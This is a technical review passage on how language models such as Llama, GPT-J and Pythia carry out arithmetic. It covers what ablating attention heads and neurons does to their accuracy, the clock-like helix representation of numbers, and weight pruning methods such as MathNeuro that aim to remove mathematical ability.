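The GSM8K losses must be relative to the starting accuracy, since the model normally solves only 14.6% of these problems. Ablating the four text heads harms performance on word problems but spares calculation, which is a single dissociation. An ablation could hardly harm calculation and spare word problems, because a model that can't calculate will get most word problems wrong too. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) has since found that heads in layers 23 to 36 of another model help plan which operation to perform. Ablating them ruined that model's accuracy on problems it normally solves.

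### Losing addition but not division, and the reverse

Zhang and colleagues found that the four operations share key heads. These heads were almost identical for addition and subtraction, while multiplication and division had more. Even exponentiation, which they tested separately, relied on heads 11.8, 12.22, 13.11 and 14.2, and one other. Ablating these five reduced the model's accuracy on powers by more than 60%. These results suggest that the model uses a common set of heads for calculation in general.

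A study of an older model from the same family points the other way. Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*, zeroed the weights of each of Llama-7B's 1,024 heads in turn. After each change they tested the model on 1,600 two-digit problems, which they worded in four ways for each operation. Of the 1,024 heads, 976 lowered average accuracy by 2% at most, and only three lowered it by 10% or more. These are the accuracies, in percent, for the five heads with the largest effects:

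| Head zeroed | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8 | 94.4 | 56.6 | 51.4 |
| 17.22 | 42.9 | 72.3 | 50.5 | 48.2 |
| 15.9 | 83.2 | 84.6 | 50.9 | 29.5 |
| 14.19 | 92.5 | 93.2 | 51.3 | 13.8 |
| 15.23 | 89.7 | 86.5 | 52.3 | 43.8 |
| 16.1 | 91.6 | 79.1 | 56.9 | 47.1 |

Without head 17.22, the model lost 54 percentage points on addition and 3 on division. Without head 14.19, it lost 4 points on addition and 38 on division. This double dissociation also holds for relative losses, which were 56% on addition and 6% on division for head 17.22, and 4% and 73% for head 14.19. Task difficulty can't explain the pattern, because division is much harder for this model than addition, and zeroing head 17.22 should have hurt division more if harder tasks were simply easier to disrupt. A floor effect can't explain division's small loss without head 17.22 either,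 since division fell by 38 points without head 14.19.

The scan also provides its own controls, because Yu and Ananiadou tested every head and so know how unusual 17.22 and 14.19 are. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) shows why controls matter. In a 7-billion-parameter model, ablating one chosen head lowered GSM8K accuracy from 68.8% to 1.4%, but ablating one of three random heads from early layers also lowered accuracy by 45 points. The paper draws no conclusion from the result.

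The separation between the operations is only partial. Head 17.22 matters for subtraction as well as addition, though the effect depends on the wording. Without it, the model lost 23% of its accuracy on two-digit subtraction on average over the four wordings, but 53% with one of them. Head 15.9 matters for every operation, especially division. Yu and Ananiadou report only accuracy, which can hide a loss of confidence, so zeroing head 14.19 may have weakened addition more than the fall from 96.8% to 92.5% suggests. The results separate addition from division, but they don't show that either head is specific to arithmetic, because Yu and Ananiadou didn't test the ablated models on other tasks.

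Yu and Ananiadou repeated the scan in GPT-J and found smaller effects but a cleaner separation between operations. Zeroing head 13.9 lowered subtraction accuracy from 78.6% to 41.8% and barely changed division accuracy (51.5% to 50.0%). Zeroing head 14.14 lowered division accuracy to 34.4% and left subtraction accuracy at 80.0%. Both heads are in the range of layers that Stolfo and colleagues had identified in the same model. Finding a double dissociation in two models, with a different pair of operations in each, is much better evidence than finding it in one.

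This can be reconciled with the shared heads in LLaMA2-7B. Zhang and colleagues compared lists of important heads, and two operations can have similar lists while depending on each head to very different degrees. They did not report ablating the heads for one operation and testing the model on the others. Llama-7B and LLaMA2-7B were also trained separately, so they may distribute arithmetic across their heads differently.

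Evidence from a newer model suggests that heads specialize somewhat by operation. In *Memory or Reasoning?*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied expressions such as (523 − 54) + 172, mainly in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They used a gradient method to estimate the effect of every connection and found three groups of expressions, each relying on similar heads: those with addition and subtraction, those with multiplication, and those with division. For example, head 32.17 carries operands to the last token in additions and subtractions, but its effect on expressions with multiplication or division was zero or negative. Head 16.17 works earlier, connecting operators with their operands inside the expression, and matters mostly for multiplication.

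Li and colleagues tested their ablations only on expressions of the form (a − b) + (c − d), because the model did poorly on long expressions with multiplication or division, so their results don't test this grouping directly. To find out what the vector at the last token contained, they inserted it into a run on an expression of zeros and checked which number the model produced. In the intact model, this recovered the final answer 81% of the time. Ablating the 16 heads that feed one late feed-forward layer (layer 36) reduced this to 26%, but the two intermediate results, a − b and c − d, were as easy to recover as before. Ablating the top 32 heads that feed an earlier layer (layer 33) made all three results harder to recover. So within a single expression, an ablation can disrupt the last step of a calculation and leave the earlier steps intact. Whether ablating Qwen's addition heads would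 spare its multiplication remains untested.

### Why no single head matters much for multiplication

In Llama-7B, zeroing any one head in the table lowers multiplication accuracy by no more than about 6 points. The low starting accuracy of 56.6% doesn't explain this, because the effect is also small on one-digit products, 93.0% of which the model gets right. Zeroing head 20.18, which Yu and Ananiadou single out for multiplication, lowers that only to 86.7%. With three-digit numbers, zeroing a different head, in layer 3, causes the largest drop, from 32.8% to 25.9%. Yu and Ananiadou leave explaining these results to later work.

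One explanation is redundancy. If two heads can each deliver the operands of a product, a scan that zeroes one head at a time will miss both. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) found such duplication in small models trained to multiply. In models with three heads, each head did a different part of the calculation. When models had more than three, several heads did the same part, and accuracy hardly improved. Because these models only multiply, the result shows that duplication is possible but doesn't establish that it occurs in Llama-7B.

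Another possibility is that multiplication needs information from more places. Mamidanna and colleagues stripped down Llama-3-8B so that only two layers pass on the particular numbers. The stripped-down model kept 98.7% of the full model's correct subtractions but only 71.0% of its correct multiplications. Llama-3.1-8B, stripped down the same way, kept only 50.3% of its correct multiplications. LLaMA2-7B had more key heads for multiplication, which also fits this explanation. However, division also had more key heads in that model, and ablating a single head is enough to cripple division in Llama-7B.

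The pattern does not hold in every model. In GPT-J, zeroing head 7.0 lowered multiplication accuracy from 71.0% to 54.0%, and zeroing head 0.11 lowered it to 53.0%. Addition was more robust in that model, staying at or above 94.0% when any one of its five most important heads was zeroed. Which operation is robust to losing a single head seems to depend more on the model than on any property of multiplication.

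To detect redundant heads, an experimenter has to ablate several at once, but a model with 1,024 heads has more than 500,000 pairs. Bair and colleagues instead ablate random subsets of heads, record the accuracy each time, and fit a regression that estimates what each head contributes. This takes up to 50 times fewer evaluations than testing heads one at a time. In Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, zeroing as few as five of the heads it found could lower the target skill by up to 60% and largely spare unrelated tasks. Keeping those heads and ablating most of the others also gave poor results, so the heads are necessary for the task but not sufficient. The regression assumes that the effects of different heads add together, which is false when one head can compensate for the loss of another.

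Some heads make arithmetic worse. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) searched for small sets of heads whose ablation improves a task. Ablating such a set raised accuracy on new arithmetic problems from 70.4% to 83.5% in SmolLM3 and from 68.0% to 74.3% in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Ablating a large group of "arithmetic heads" could therefore remove helpful and harmful heads together, making the helpful ones seem less important than they are.

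### The few routes that direct sums need

Mamidanna and colleagues removed as much communication between tokens as they could while keeping the model's arithmetic correct.

In the first 15 layers of Llama-3-8B (0 to 14), the researchers kept each token's vector from carrying specific information about the other tokens. They replaced the vector with its average over many prompts that have the same token in that place but different numbers elsewhere. In "42 + 20 =", for example, the vector at 20 still represents 20 and the fact that it follows a plus sign, but contains nothing about the 42. In layers 15 and 16, only the last token could attend to the others. After that, the calculation continued at the last token with no further information from the others. (All tokens could still attend to the marker that opens the text, which the model needs to work properly.) With these restrictions, the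 model correctly answered 99.5% of the three-number sums that the full model got right.

The two layers are also necessary, or nearly so. In the full model, Mamidanna and colleagues stopped the last token from reading the numbers and operators in one layer at a time. This caused a large loss on every type of sum they tested when done in layer 15, and a loss on all but two when done in layer 16.

The stripped-down model needs very few of the 64 heads in these layers. On three-number additions, it still got 95.5% right after the researchers removed the 59 least important heads. Removing two more lowered accuracy to 64.5%, and removing a third, head 15.13, lowered it to 8.5%. The last heads removed included one for each number. Head 16.21 attends to the first, head 15.13 to the second and head 15.3 to the third. But the stripped-down model has no other way to get the numbers to the last token,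 so removing the same heads from the full model might do less damage.

The routes work for direct sums in several wordings, including "What is the sum of A and B?", but they fail on code. Given a short Python program that sets a and b and prints a + b, the full model predicts the output 99.9% of the time, and the stripped-down version gets only 0.1% of those cases right. It does about as badly on stories about cookies. This is probably because code and stories require some work before the last token. The model has to connect "a" with its value, or infer from "gave" that it should subtract, and the stripped-down version blocks the flow of that information between earlier tokens.

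The two layers are not enough for word problems, but that doesn't show whether word problems need them. This matters for removing arithmetic, because if the model can get a story's numbers to the last token through other layers, it would still be able to do the arithmetic in word problems after the direct routes are cut. The results from LLaMA2-7B suggest otherwise, since ablating heads that Zhang and colleagues found with simple sums also reduced the model's accuracy by about half on GSM8K and two-thirds on SVAMP.

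The routes also span more layers in other models. Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J needed seven or eight layers of transfer instead of two, and even then kept only 62% to 65% of their correct additions. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) found a similar difference between models in a related task, copying the final answer out of written steps. The heads that do this were concentrated in layers 10 to 15 in a Llama model but spread out in a Qwen model, where accuracy changed sharply only after 14 or 15 heads were ablated. A short list of heads from a Llama model is therefore a poor guide to how many heads would need to be ablated in other models.

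### From head 17.22 to the neurons for "8"

Zeroing a head shows that the model needs it but not how it contributes to the answer. Yu and Ananiadou traced this for head 17.22 with the prompt "3+5=". They ran Llama-7B with and without the head and looked for the neurons whose contribution to the answer had changed most. They measure the contribution of neuron $n$ as the rise in the log-probability of "8" when its output joins the residual stream:

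$$\text{importance}(n) = \log p(8 \mid x + a + h_n v_n) - \log p(8 \mid x + a)$$

Here $x$ is the vector that enters the layer, $a$ is the output of the layer's attention heads, and $h_n v_n$ is the neuron's activation times its fixed vector.

Three neurons stood out, in layers 19, 25 and 28. The layer-28 neuron's fixed vector raises the scores of "8", "eight", "VIII" and the words for eight in French, German and Italian. Ablating head 17.22 reduced this neuron's activation from 6.21 to 0.95. The output of the layer-19 neuron also helps to activate the other two. So the head receives information about 3 and 5 from earlier layers and activates neurons that promote 8.

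Yu and Ananiadou then tested all one-digit additions and subtractions. For each problem, they selected the most important neurons in layers 17 to 31 and switched off either only those neurons or all the others in these layers.

| Neurons selected for each problem | Accuracy lost with only these off | Accuracy lost with all other late neurons off |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 100% | 3.9% |
| 50 | 96.0% | 7.8% |
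| 20 | 86.8% | 18.4% |
| 10 | 68.4% | 38.2% |

Switching off 99 of the about 165,000 neurons in these layers removes every correct answer. The researchers picked a new set of 99 for each problem, choosing neurons that promote its answer. For 3 + 5 they switched off neurons that promote "8". A model without those neurons might also fail to continue "five, six, seven", but they did not test this. The result shows that a few late neurons produce any given answer. It does not show that a single set of 99 neurons does all the addition and subtraction.

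The other cases were less clear-cut. For one-digit division, which they traced from head 14.19, switching off the top 99 neurons reduced accuracy by 84.6%, but keeping only those neurons still reduced it by 48.7%. For subtraction in GPT-J, the reductions were 58.4% and 37.5%. In both cases, a good part of the calculation depends on neurons outside the selected set.

Yu and Ananiadou found one fixed set of neurons in the early layers that matters for many problems. They looked for neurons whose output becomes recognisable as numbers or operations after an attention layer transforms it. Switching off 1,953 of these, about 1% of the neurons in layers 0 to 15, reduced accuracy on one-digit addition and subtraction by 53.9%. Switching off the same number of random neurons reduced it by 2.6%. Since they chose these neurons for their connection to number concepts in general, the model may well need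 them for other uses of numbers too.

Yu and Ananiadou suggest that head 17.22 stores what the model needs to remember one-digit sums. They compared answer digits that require a carry, like the 5 in 15 + 37 = 52, with digits that don't, like the 4 in 15 + 32 = 47. Zeroing the head hurt addition about equally in both cases (57.1% and 59.2%), so the head must do more than handle carrying. But the result would be the same if the head only delivered the operands, since the model needs them for every digit. Delivery seems the simpler explanation, given what later studies found about operand heads.

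### Keeping only the arithmetic neurons

Yu and Ananiadou also used their method to prune Llama-7B. They picked the 500 most important late neurons for each one-digit problem in all four operations and permanently deleted all the other neurons in layers 17 to 31, which left about 5% of the late neurons. They then trained a small set of added weights in layer 9 on 18,000 two-digit problems and tested the model on 2,000 others.

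After extra training, the pruned model got 82.3% right. The original model had scored 62.9%, partly because the test included negative results, which it handles badly. With the same training but no pruning, accuracy was 89.3%. A model that kept an equal number of random late neurons reached only 17.1% after the same training, so the selected neurons clearly matter for two-digit arithmetic, even though the researchers chose them using one-digit problems. It is less clear how well the pruned model could calculate before the extra training, since the researchers report its accuracy only afterwards.

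This experiment preserves the model's arithmetic without trying to preserve its other abilities, and the researchers did not report how the pruned model performed on other tasks. They also did not try to remove arithmetic by deleting the selected 5% of neurons and keeping the other 95%. Their result therefore does not show whether the remaining neurons could take over the calculation, or how much else the model would lose.

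## Ablating the neurons that produce the answer

Once attention heads have brought the operands and the operator to the equals sign, neurons in the later feed-forward layers use them to compute an answer. Researchers disagree about whether these neurons apply many small, separate rules or carry out a single procedure that works like turning the hands of a clock. If they apply separate rules, ablating the neurons for a few rules should cause errors in some calculations, whereas if they carry out a single procedure, ablating part of it should affect every calculation.

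### How Llama-3-8B gets from 226 − 68 to 158

In Llama 3, the pattern that neuron $n$ detects consists of two lists of weights, $g_n$ and $u_n$. The neuron compares each list with the incoming vector $x$ and multiplies the results:

$$h_n = \sigma(g_n \cdot x)\,(u_n \cdot x)$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that passes positive values and nearly blocks negative ones. The neuron's output vector $v_n$ is fixed, so the prompt determines only how strongly the neuron acts and whether it raises or lowers the scores of its favoured tokens.

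Nikankin and colleagues followed this process through Llama-3-8B. In the first layer, some neurons respond to single numbers. One fires on numbers above 100, such as 226, and another on numbers that end in 8, such as 68. Heads 16.21 and 15.13, the operand heads that Mamidanna and colleagues also found, then copy the two numbers to the equals sign, and head 2.2 copies the operator. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to read the answer from the residual stream, and these worked reliably only at the equals sign from layer 16 on.

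The researchers plotted the activation of each neuron in those later layers for all pairs of operands and found that many neurons activate according to a recognisable rule, which they call a heuristic.

| Type of rule | Example of when a neuron fires |
|---|---|
| Range | The result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | The result of a subtraction is divisible by 8 |
| Digit pattern | The result of an addition has a 6 in the tens place |
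| Identical operands | Both numbers in a subtraction are the same, so the answer is 0 |
| Several results | The result of a division is 4, 5 or 7 |

Neurons that respond to both operands usually promote the matching answers directly. Others respond to only one operand, for example when it leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 5. These neurons often write information that later neurons use.

The rules' effects add up. Suppose that, alongside the neuron for results between 150 and 180, one neuron promotes numbers that end in 8 and another promotes numbers with a 5 in the tens place. If each adds one point, 158 gets three points and every other number gets at most two. Removing the range neuron leaves 158 tied with 58, 258 and others, while removing the tens neuron leaves it tied with 168 and 178. In the real model, many more neurons contribute, so losing one usually matters much less.

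### How many neurons the circuit needs

The circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96 but varied by operation. Addition, subtraction and division reached 0.96 to 0.98 with six heads each, while multiplication needed 20 heads to reach 0.90. This fits the suggestion that multiplication needs information from more places. At this stage, the circuit still included every feed-forward layer in full.

Nikankin and colleagues then ranked the neurons in the last 16 layers by activation patching and replaced the activations of all but the most important with their averages. Keeping about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, was enough for high faithfulness. That makes 3,200 neurons for each operation, out of about 229,000 in those layers.

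The researchers could assign a rule to 91% of these 3,200 neurons. For example, if a rule covered 1,000 pairs of operands, they took the 1,000 pairs on which a neuron was most active or, for rules about results, did most to promote the right answer. The neuron got the label if the rule covered at least 600 of those pairs. The researchers chose this 60% threshold by estimating false labels by hand. Some neurons may still match a rule by chance, because the list of possible rules was long, with overlapping ranges, eleven divisors and many digit patterns. The 91% figure shows that most of the important neurons have some regularity, but the labels may not fully describe them.

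The four operations use partly different neurons. Nikankin and colleagues estimate that roughly 45% of the important neurons are unique to an operation. This figure comes from comparing the lists of important neurons for two operations at a time. On average, 54% of the neurons that were on at least one list were on both. If each list has 3,200 neurons, about 2,240 are shared, which is 70% of each list and leaves only 30% unshared. Ablating all the subtraction neurons would therefore remove most of the addition neurons too.

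Selecting neurons another way gives a much lower overlap. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked in Llama 3 8B for the neurons whose activity best distinguishes the sums of individual digits, such as 7 + 1 in the units place. The top 100 neurons for addition and subtraction overlapped by only 9% to 20%, depending on the digit. These neurons carry information about digits, but the ranking doesn't measure how much the answer depends on each one. Patching measures that dependence, so the 70% overlap from patching is probably the better guide to what an ablation would damage.

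### Removing one rule, and removing every rule behind a sum

Nikankin and colleagues tested their account with two ablations. In one, they set to zero all the neurons labeled with a given rule, such as responding to an even first operand. They tested the model on 100 sums that fit the rule and 100 that don't, all of which the intact model got right. On the sums that fit, accuracy fell by 29 percentage points on average, from 95%. For most rules, accuracy fell less on the other sums.

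Comparing the two groups of sums matters because zeroing neurons can do damage without removing any information about the problem. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports that zeroing 12 selected neurons in Qwen3-0.6B cut the right answer's lead on questions about capital cities by 27%, but replacing their activations with those from other questions changed almost nothing. These neurons had nearly the same activation on every question. Losing such a constant signal would probably affect sums that fit a rule and sums that don't about equally, so it can't easily explain the difference Nikankin and colleagues found.

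The model still got about two-thirds of the affected sums right. One reason is that a neuron may not fire on every case its label covers. A neuron for even first operands, for instance, may fire on most of them but not on 226. The other reason is that several unrelated rules support each answer, so 158 can keep the highest score when one of them is removed.

In the other experiment, the researchers listed the rules that apply to a particular sum, ablated the neurons that match those rules best, and checked whether the answer changed. Accuracy fell much further than when they ablated the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. This is a demanding control because the control neurons also matter for arithmetic, just not for that sum. The same pattern appeared in Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, and more strongly in Llama-3-70B.

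Nikankin and colleagues repeated the experiment on copies of Pythia-6.9B saved during training, from step 23,000 to the final step, 143,000. Ablating 25 neurons per layer, chosen separately for each sum, brought accuracy close to zero in every copy. They took this as evidence that the model had relied on such rules since early in training, with no separate mechanism producing the answers. But if another mechanism also promoted its answers through these neurons, the ablation would block it too.

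Pythia is also weak at arithmetic. With operands up to 300, it gets 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right. Its 75% on divisions overstates its ability, because the test drops remainders and the correct answer to half of the problems is 0. The near-zero result was measured only on sums that the model got right before the ablation.

Neither experiment directly provides a way to make every sum fail. Ablating one type of rule leaves most answers intact, even among the sums it covers. Ablating the neurons behind 226 − 68 works for that problem, but 417 + 35 depends partly on other neurons. Yu and Ananiadou's 99 neurons have the same limitation because they were also chosen separately for each problem. A developer needs one fixed set that covers the rules for all sums, and it will be much larger than the 25 neurons per layer that are enough for a single sum.

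Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 sums that Llama-3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones matched more rules on average, but the neurons involved contributed slightly less in total to the right answer. Ablating part of that contribution would therefore probably make the model fail first on the sums it gets right by the smallest margins, while it could still do the rest.

### The same neurons for symbols, stories and code

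In July 2026, Naganna and colleagues tested fixed sets of neurons. They ranked neurons separately for symbolic sums, word problems and Python code in their three Llama 3 models, and kept only those that ranked highly in all three formats. In Llama-3-8B, this left 784 neurons for addition, 803 for subtraction, 733 for multiplication and 768 for division. Random lists would have shared almost no neurons. The three formats' lists shared the largest fraction of their neurons when each list contained about 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Lower-ranked neurons were more specific to one format.

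Although code and stories need more communication between tokens than bare sums, the calculation itself seems to happen at the same layer in all three formats. In Llama-3-8B, layer 19 was the first layer where a classifier could read the answer more than half of the time, whether the problem was a sum, a story or a program.

Naganna and colleagues ran two opposite tests on the shared neurons. In the first, they replaced all the other neurons in the later layers with their averages. For addition and subtraction, faithfulness came close to that of the full model with about 100 to 500 neurons per layer. For multiplication and division, it improved more gradually as the researchers added neurons. In the second test, they replaced only the shared neurons. Faithfulness fell quickly, while replacing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

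The knockout is the more relevant test for removing arithmetic, because the same neurons were removed for every problem with a given operator. It also suggests that rewording a problem as a story or a program wouldn't get around the ablation. But the researchers measured faithfulness rather than accuracy, so a small average fall in faithfulness could mean many wrong answers with narrow margins or a few with wide ones.

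Naganna and colleagues also tried to repair failures. They looked for calculations that a model got right in one format but wrong in another, such as a product it could compute in Python but not in symbols. They then copied the shared neurons' activations at the last token from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

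The researchers concluded that when a model fails in one format, it is usually because the shared neurons are in the wrong state, not because it uses different neurons. That may be right, but the repair is weaker evidence for it than the percentages suggest, because many of the shared neurons promote particular results. Copying their activations from a run that reached 158 therefore partly copies the answer. The experiment does show that these neurons can determine the answer in any of the three formats, which is what matters for an ablation.

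The neurons' rules are less consistent across formats than their locations. Only 53.9% of the labelled addition neurons in Llama-3-8B got exactly the same types of rule in all three formats, though chance would give only about 5%. The average over the four operations was 30.6%. Partial agreement was much higher. For example, a neuron that detects a range of results in symbolic sums may also match a digit pattern in code.

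The attention heads and the layers before layer 16 kept working in all of these tests, so the shared neurons are sufficient only once the rest of the model has processed the problem and moved the numbers to the last token. The results for division are also less reliable, because the test problems had few distinct answers (96 for symbolic sums). Copying activations from word problems repaired about 90% of the failed symbolic divisions. Copying from code gave more variable results, which got worse as the researchers included more neurons.

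### The clock account of addition

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* describes a process much closer to an algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied addition of numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and found that the models represent a number $a$ approximately with nine quantities: its size, and a sine and a cosine for each of four periods.

$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right], \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

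Each period works like a dial. The ten-position dial shows a number's last digit, the two-position dial shows whether it is odd or even, and the 100-position dial shows roughly how large it is. Together with the size term, the dials form a spiral, which the paper calls a helix.

To add 26 and 32, the model would turn each dial to the position for 26 and then onward by 32. The ten-position dial goes from 6 to 8, and the 100-position dial from 26 to 58. A network could calculate the new position with a standard identity:

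$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

In GPT-J, attention heads bring the two spirals to the last token. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the spiral for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into scores for possible answers.

The evidence for the spiral itself is good. When Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first operand in GPT-J and then restored the original operand's vector, the right answer's score rose by up to 8.34. Restoring only the nine-quantity approximation of that vector raised the score by up to 7.21. An approximation fitted to numbers in scrambled order had no such effect. Removing the spiral's few directions from the vector did about as much damage as removing the whole vector.

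Ablating the spiral probably wouldn't count as removing arithmetic, though it looks like a very small target. The model uses the spiral to represent the number 26 before doing anything with it. Without the spiral, the model may fail at sums because it can no longer tell what the numbers are, much as a patient with secondary acalculia may fail because of trouble reading. The spiral also matters for other tasks, including subtracting 23 and finding x in an equation.

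Kantamneni and Tegmark then looked at the neurons that use the spiral. When they kept 4,587 of them, or 1% of GPT-J's total, and replaced the rest with their averages, the model could still complete 80% of its prompts. The activity of these 4,587 neurons rises and falls with the same four periods. When the researchers replaced this activity with values calculated from a formula based on the spiral, the model performed about 75% as well as it did with the real values.

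GPT-J's mistakes also fit this account. When it gives a wrong number, the number is exactly 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and exactly 10 too high in 27.9%. The numbers 48, 58 and 68 have the same positions on the three smaller dials, so they differ only in the size term and on the 100-position dial, where each is only a tenth of a turn from the next.

Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the models use the identity above, but they couldn't isolate that calculation, so the account is not yet a full algorithm. They note that the clock may be only one of several methods in use. The spiral for the sum explained less in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models, and the spiral worked less well for multiplying by 1.5 or dividing by 5 than for adding. The clock therefore explains addition in GPT-J better than it explains arithmetic in general.

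### What each account predicts about losing a few neurons

If neurons implement separate rules, ablating a few should affect only the problems those rules cover. Without the neurons for results between 150 and 180, the model should be more likely to get 226 − 68 = 158 wrong, but 226 − 200 = 26 should be unaffected. If neurons turn the dials of a clock, ablating those for one dial should affect every problem, and the mistakes should follow a pattern. Without the 100-position dial, for example, the model could still work out that 26 + 32 ends in 8 but would have trouble telling 58 from 48 or 68. Losing only the 10-position dial should do less harm, because the 2-position and 5-position dials together determine the last digit.

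These predictions are hard to test because one neuron can fit both accounts. A neuron that fires when the result leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 5 fits the rule account, but it can also be part of the five-position dial. Under either account, zeroing only that neuron should do the most harm to sums with a remainder of 2. So even if zeroing neurons with a given label mainly harms matching sums, as was found, the model could still be using a clock. Range neurons are better evidence for separate rules, because a neuron that belongs only to the 100-position dial and fires between 150 and 180 should also fire between 50 and 80. Nikankin and colleagues accept that periodic patterns play a part but regard them as one kind of rule among several.

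Baeumel and colleagues divide the work differently, with separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits. In Llama 3 8B, they ran 347 + 231 and replaced the activity of the units group with its activity on 261 + 512. The answer changed from 578 to 573, with the last digit now matching that of 773, the second sum. Over 200 pairs of additions without carrying, replacing one group produced exactly the intended answer in 51% of cases for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. If the groups are independent, ablating the units group could make nearly every answer wrong but still close. The groups cover about 60% of the feed-forward neurons in an average layer, so this account doesn't identify a small set to ablate.

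In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of ablating a few neurons. They used a training procedure to find the directions in Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream that carry the sum of two numbers. The sum appears in layer 18. Of the more than 14,000 neurons in that layer, they selected the 28 whose output vectors line up best with those directions, and tested the model on additions of numbers from 1 to 100.

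| Change to the neurons in layer 18 | Additions correct |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| The 28 neurons set to zero | 24% |
| The 28 neurons' activations reversed in sign | 3% |
| All the other neurons set to zero | 86% |

The last row is a stronger control than removing 28 random neurons would be. The model can lose more than 99% of the layer and still add, though it makes more mistakes when both operands are large. The researchers think they may have missed some neurons with long periods, which would help with large numbers.

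The 28 neurons form separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, much as the clock account predicts. Two of the neurons track whether the result is odd or even. When Feucht and colleagues zeroed only these two on questions such as "what month is six months after August?", the model shifted probability from the right month to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity. Losing one dial should cause this kind of regular error, although the researchers showed it for months, not for ordinary sums. The experiment also shows feed-forward neurons doing a job that *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) had assigned mainly to attention layers.

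It may seem surprising that 28 neurons matter so much when the circuit that Nikankin and colleagues found has 3,200. The two groups studied closely related models, but they probably looked at different stages of the calculation. Llama-3.1-8B combines the operands in layer 18. The 3,200 neurons are spread over 16 layers, and many of them promote particular answers, which is closer to the later stage that Kantamneni and Tegmark describe in GPT-J. The model may need only a few neurons to form the sum but many to turn it into one of a thousand possible tokens. If so, someone who wants all additions to fail should start where the model forms the sum.

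Even there, zeroing the 28 neurons leaves about a quarter of the answers correct, compared with 0.5% for guessing, so other parts of the model must still supply much of what it needs for those sums. Feucht and colleagues studied only addition, so subtraction and multiplication may depend on other neurons. The 28 neurons also affect more than written sums, since zeroing them lowered accuracy on the questions about months from 81% to 37%.

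## Pruning weights to remove mathematics as a whole

Zeroing 28 neurons can stop a model from adding most pairs of numbers, but mathematical ability as a whole includes much more than addition. Several groups have tried to remove all of it. They measure success on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), most often GSM8K, instead of on bare sums.

In one GSM8K problem, Betty wants a wallet that costs $100. She has half the money, her parents give her $15, and her grandparents give her twice as much as her parents. How much more does she need? To answer, a model has to interpret the story, plan the calculation, compute the intermediate values (50, 30 and 95) and the answer (5), and write the steps in a sensible order. A mistake at any stage usually makes the final answer wrong.

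Small losses also compound over several steps. If a model gets each step of a five-step problem right 95% of the time, it solves 77% of such problems. If damage lowers that to 60% per step, it solves only 8%. A multiple-choice question may need just one decision, so it could make the same damage much harder to see.

The required answer format also affects the score. In *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages*, Shomali, Victor and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 4B on 200 GSM8K problems. The model scored 73.5% when the scoring program required the prescribed wording for the final answer, and 81.5% when the program accepted any number it found.

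### MathNeuro: subtracting the weights for general text

*Math Neurosurgery* (Christ, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) introduces MathNeuro, the best-known attempt to remove mathematics by pruning (permanently setting weights to zero). MathNeuro selects individual weights, which are much smaller units than heads or neurons. It requires only running the model on some text and recording how active its components are, without patching or gradients.

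A weight $W_{ij}$ multiplies input $j$ of a layer and adds the result to output $i$. MathNeuro scores each weight in the attention and feed-forward layers by its size times the activity of its input, summed over $N$ samples of text:

$$S_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{N} |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j^{k} \rVert_2$$

Here $X_j^k$ is the list of values that input $j$ takes over the tokens of sample $k$, and the double bars give the length of that list as a vector (the square root of the sum of squares). The score comes from Wanda, a method for shrinking models that deletes the weights with the lowest scores. MathNeuro looks at the highest scores instead. It computes them once on mathematics problems and once on general text, takes the top $K$ percent of each layer's weights for both, and keeps only the weights that are on the mathematics list but not on the general one:

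$$T_{\text{math}} = \text{Top}K_{\text{math}} \setminus \text{Top}K_{\text{general}}$$

Take an invented layer with five weights, and let $K$ be 40%, so that each list has two entries.

| Weight | Size | Input activity, mathematics | Input activity, general text | Mathematics score | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 8 | 9 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| B | 0.9 | 4 | 1 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.2 | 10 | 10 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
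| D | 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| E | 0.1 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The mathematics list contains A and B, and the general list contains A and D. MathNeuro subtracts the general list from the mathematics list, so it prunes only B. Without the subtraction, it would also prune A, the most important weight for general text.

The size of B is the same in both calculations, so only how active its input is can make it "mathematical". MathNeuro in effect selects large weights whose inputs are more active on mathematics problems than on general text. Those inputs could carry intermediate results, but they could also respond to digits, dollar signs or the style of a worked solution. The score doesn't measure whether a weight pushes the model towards the right answer, which activation patching is at least meant to measure.

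### What the pruned models lost

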